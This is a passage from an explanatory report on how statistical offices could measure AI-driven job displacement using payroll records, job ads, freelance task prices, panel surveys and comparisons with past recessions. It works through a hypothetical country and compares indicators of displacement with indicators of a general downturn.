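Payroll data are incomplete too. The ADP sample includes few firms with fewer than ten employees. Job titles are missing for about 30 per cent of the sample, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues filled in what they could from workers' other records. The employment gap they measure is larger in these data than in national surveys, and it shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. Many poorer countries have social-security records, but if these lack occupation codes, analysts would have to use industries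 such as call centres and banks as a stand-in for occupations.

As in the Brazilian tariff studies, the records cannot show what became of a person who leaves them.

### Advertisements and platform prices

Job advertisements appear before anyone is hired or dismissed, so they should change before employment does. In Morocco, Fotopoulou and colleagues found that the hiring rate on LinkedIn tended to move in the same direction as official employment one quarter later. The size of the movements differed considerably, perhaps because LinkedIn mostly covers formal office jobs. This narrow coverage is a serious flaw for measuring national employment, but matters much less for tracking the jobs most at risk from AI.

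Job advertisements can also reveal changes within a job. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used AI models to list the tasks in about 9.4 million American job postings and judge how many of them generative AI could do or speed up. The average share of such tasks fell from the third quarter of 2023. Shifts in which jobs firms advertised accounted for 52 per cent of the decline, and changes to the tasks within similar jobs for 39.5 per cent. Tracking a fixed list of exposed occupations would therefore capture only part of the adjustment. It could miss, for example, a clerk's job that no longer includes typing but involves more customer visits.

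Employers may also advertise more jobs that they have little intention of filling, because AI makes the advertisements easy to write. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention this risk, which would make hiring look healthier than it is.

For freelancers, the nearest equivalent is the price of a fixed task, which Hasan suggested tracking. Unlike a platform's average price, it does not rise when the cheapest orders vanish. A monthly index could cover tasks such as translating 1,000 words from English to French or designing a simple logo. Platforms know where their freelancers live, so they could publish separate figures for Kenya or Bangladesh, which researchers who collect public job posts usually cannot do.

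### Following people and asking what they earn

Records and advertisements can show that jobs have disappeared, but finding out what happened to the workers requires repeated interviews with the same people. A panel the size of the invented country's survey would include about 430 displaced workers. If a fifth of them were unemployed a year later, the estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a country where most displaced clerks turn to informal work from one where most stay unemployed.

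To follow displaced workers over time, interviewers would have to find them again, and a clerk who gives up her flat and returns to her parents' village is among the hardest to find. India's labour force survey visits each household four times, a month apart, which is too few visits to follow someone through a year. A cheaper option is to ask every respondent what job they held twelve months ago and whether it came with a contract or social insurance. Respondents will misremember some details, but few will forget having had a job such as bank clerk.

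Earnings questions are most useful alongside these questions about past work, because average informal earnings would hardly change even though the clerk's own income might have halved. Suppose that 60 per cent of workers in the invented country are informal and that four fifths of the displaced join them. The informal workforce would grow by about 1.2 per cent. In the model by Montes-Rojas and colleagues, with constant prices, informal earnings would then fall by about 0.4 per cent. The survey could not reliably detect so small a fall, because its margin of error is more than 2 per cent if earnings are about as unequal as is common among the self-employed.

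### Telling AI from a recession

Firms also stop hiring young people in recessions. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares recent American records with those from the downturns of 2001 and 2008–09, using the same list of exposed industries and following each period for about three years. The table converts the paper's estimates to percentages.

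| Change in employment | From 2000 to early 2004 | From 2007 to early 2011 | From 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Aged 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Aged 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Aged 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |

Young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by a similar amount in all three periods, between 15 and 18 per cent relative to older workers and other industries. A fall in young people's relative employment therefore cannot distinguish AI from a recession. Older workers' employment in exposed industries is more informative because it fell in both earlier downturns but not in the recent period, though the recent estimate is too imprecise to show growth.

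Rising interest rates are another possible explanation for the decline among young workers. Merola and colleagues cite critics who point out that the decline began before ChatGPT's release and coincided with higher rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. They describe the pattern but do not claim to have shown that AI caused it.

In a national American household survey, Meng and Chen found that young people's employment in exposed occupations was about 12 per cent lower in relative terms between July 2025 and September 2026 than in most of 2022. The corresponding gap in unemployment moved by only 0.1 points, well within the margin of error. The employment estimate is fragile, shrinking to about 2 per cent when every occupation in every state counts equally.

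A statistics office with little money could publish five indicators together and look for the following pattern.

| Indicator | If AI is displacing workers | In a general recession |
|---|---|---|
| Formal jobs in exposed occupations | Fall while other formal jobs hold steady or grow | Fall along with jobs in building, shops and factories |
| Hires into those occupations, by age | Fall mostly among the under-25s, while older workers keep their jobs | Fall at all ages, and older workers lose jobs too |
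| Work and earnings of people who held such a job a year ago | Worse than for people who left other formal jobs | Worse for people who left any formal job |
| Prices of fixed tasks on platforms | Fall for simple writing and translation, hold for work AI does badly | Fall for most tasks |
| Headline unemployment | Little change | Often rises, though Indonesia's barely did in 1998 |

Sales data help distinguish displacement from weak demand. If a bank's back office shrinks while the bank handles more accounts, weak demand is unlikely to be the reason. The test works less well for outsourcing. When a foreign client cancels a contract, exposed jobs disappear while the rest of the economy is largely unaffected, whether the client is short of money or has replaced the work with a chatbot. Only the firms and their clients know the reason, so employer surveys would need a question about lost contracts.

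The pattern also depends on AI affecting beginners first. If later systems replace experienced accountants, older workers in exposed occupations will lose jobs as well, and the second row of the table will look the way it would in a recession. The comparison with other formal jobs would still distinguish displacement from a recession.

Statistical offices should choose the list of occupations and the comparison group before they see the results. Among dozens of occupations, an analyst who looks long enough will find some that have shrunk. Meng and Chen acknowledge that they made many of their choices after seeing their main estimates.

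### Why keep the headline rate

Statisticians should keep the unemployment rate as it is defined now and publish other measures beside it. A United Nations note on the 2013 standards describes the concept of unemployment as useful but insufficient as a single measure. Widening the definition to cover displaced workers would make the figures hard to compare over time, as a new definition did in Indonesia in 2001.

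The headline rate also depends less on what people say they want. LU4 relies on such answers, which the men in Odisha seem to have overstated. Few governments would cut interest rates or extend benefits based on those answers alone.

Analysts need the headline rate above all to interpret the other indicators. If formal office jobs fall and unemployment jumps in every region and age group, a recession is the first explanation to consider. If the same jobs fall while unemployment stays flat, displacement into informal work becomes more likely.

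Statistical offices could make the unemployment rate more useful at almost no cost by publishing it by education as well as by age. Suppose the invented country's labour force includes 4 million graduates, 10 per cent of whom are unemployed, and all the displaced workers are graduates. If a fifth of the displaced search for work, graduate unemployment rises by 1.7 points, ten times the rise in the national rate. The survey includes only about 5,000 graduates, so the margin of error is also about 1.7 points, which puts the rise on the edge of detection. The rise in the national rate would be less than half its margin of error.
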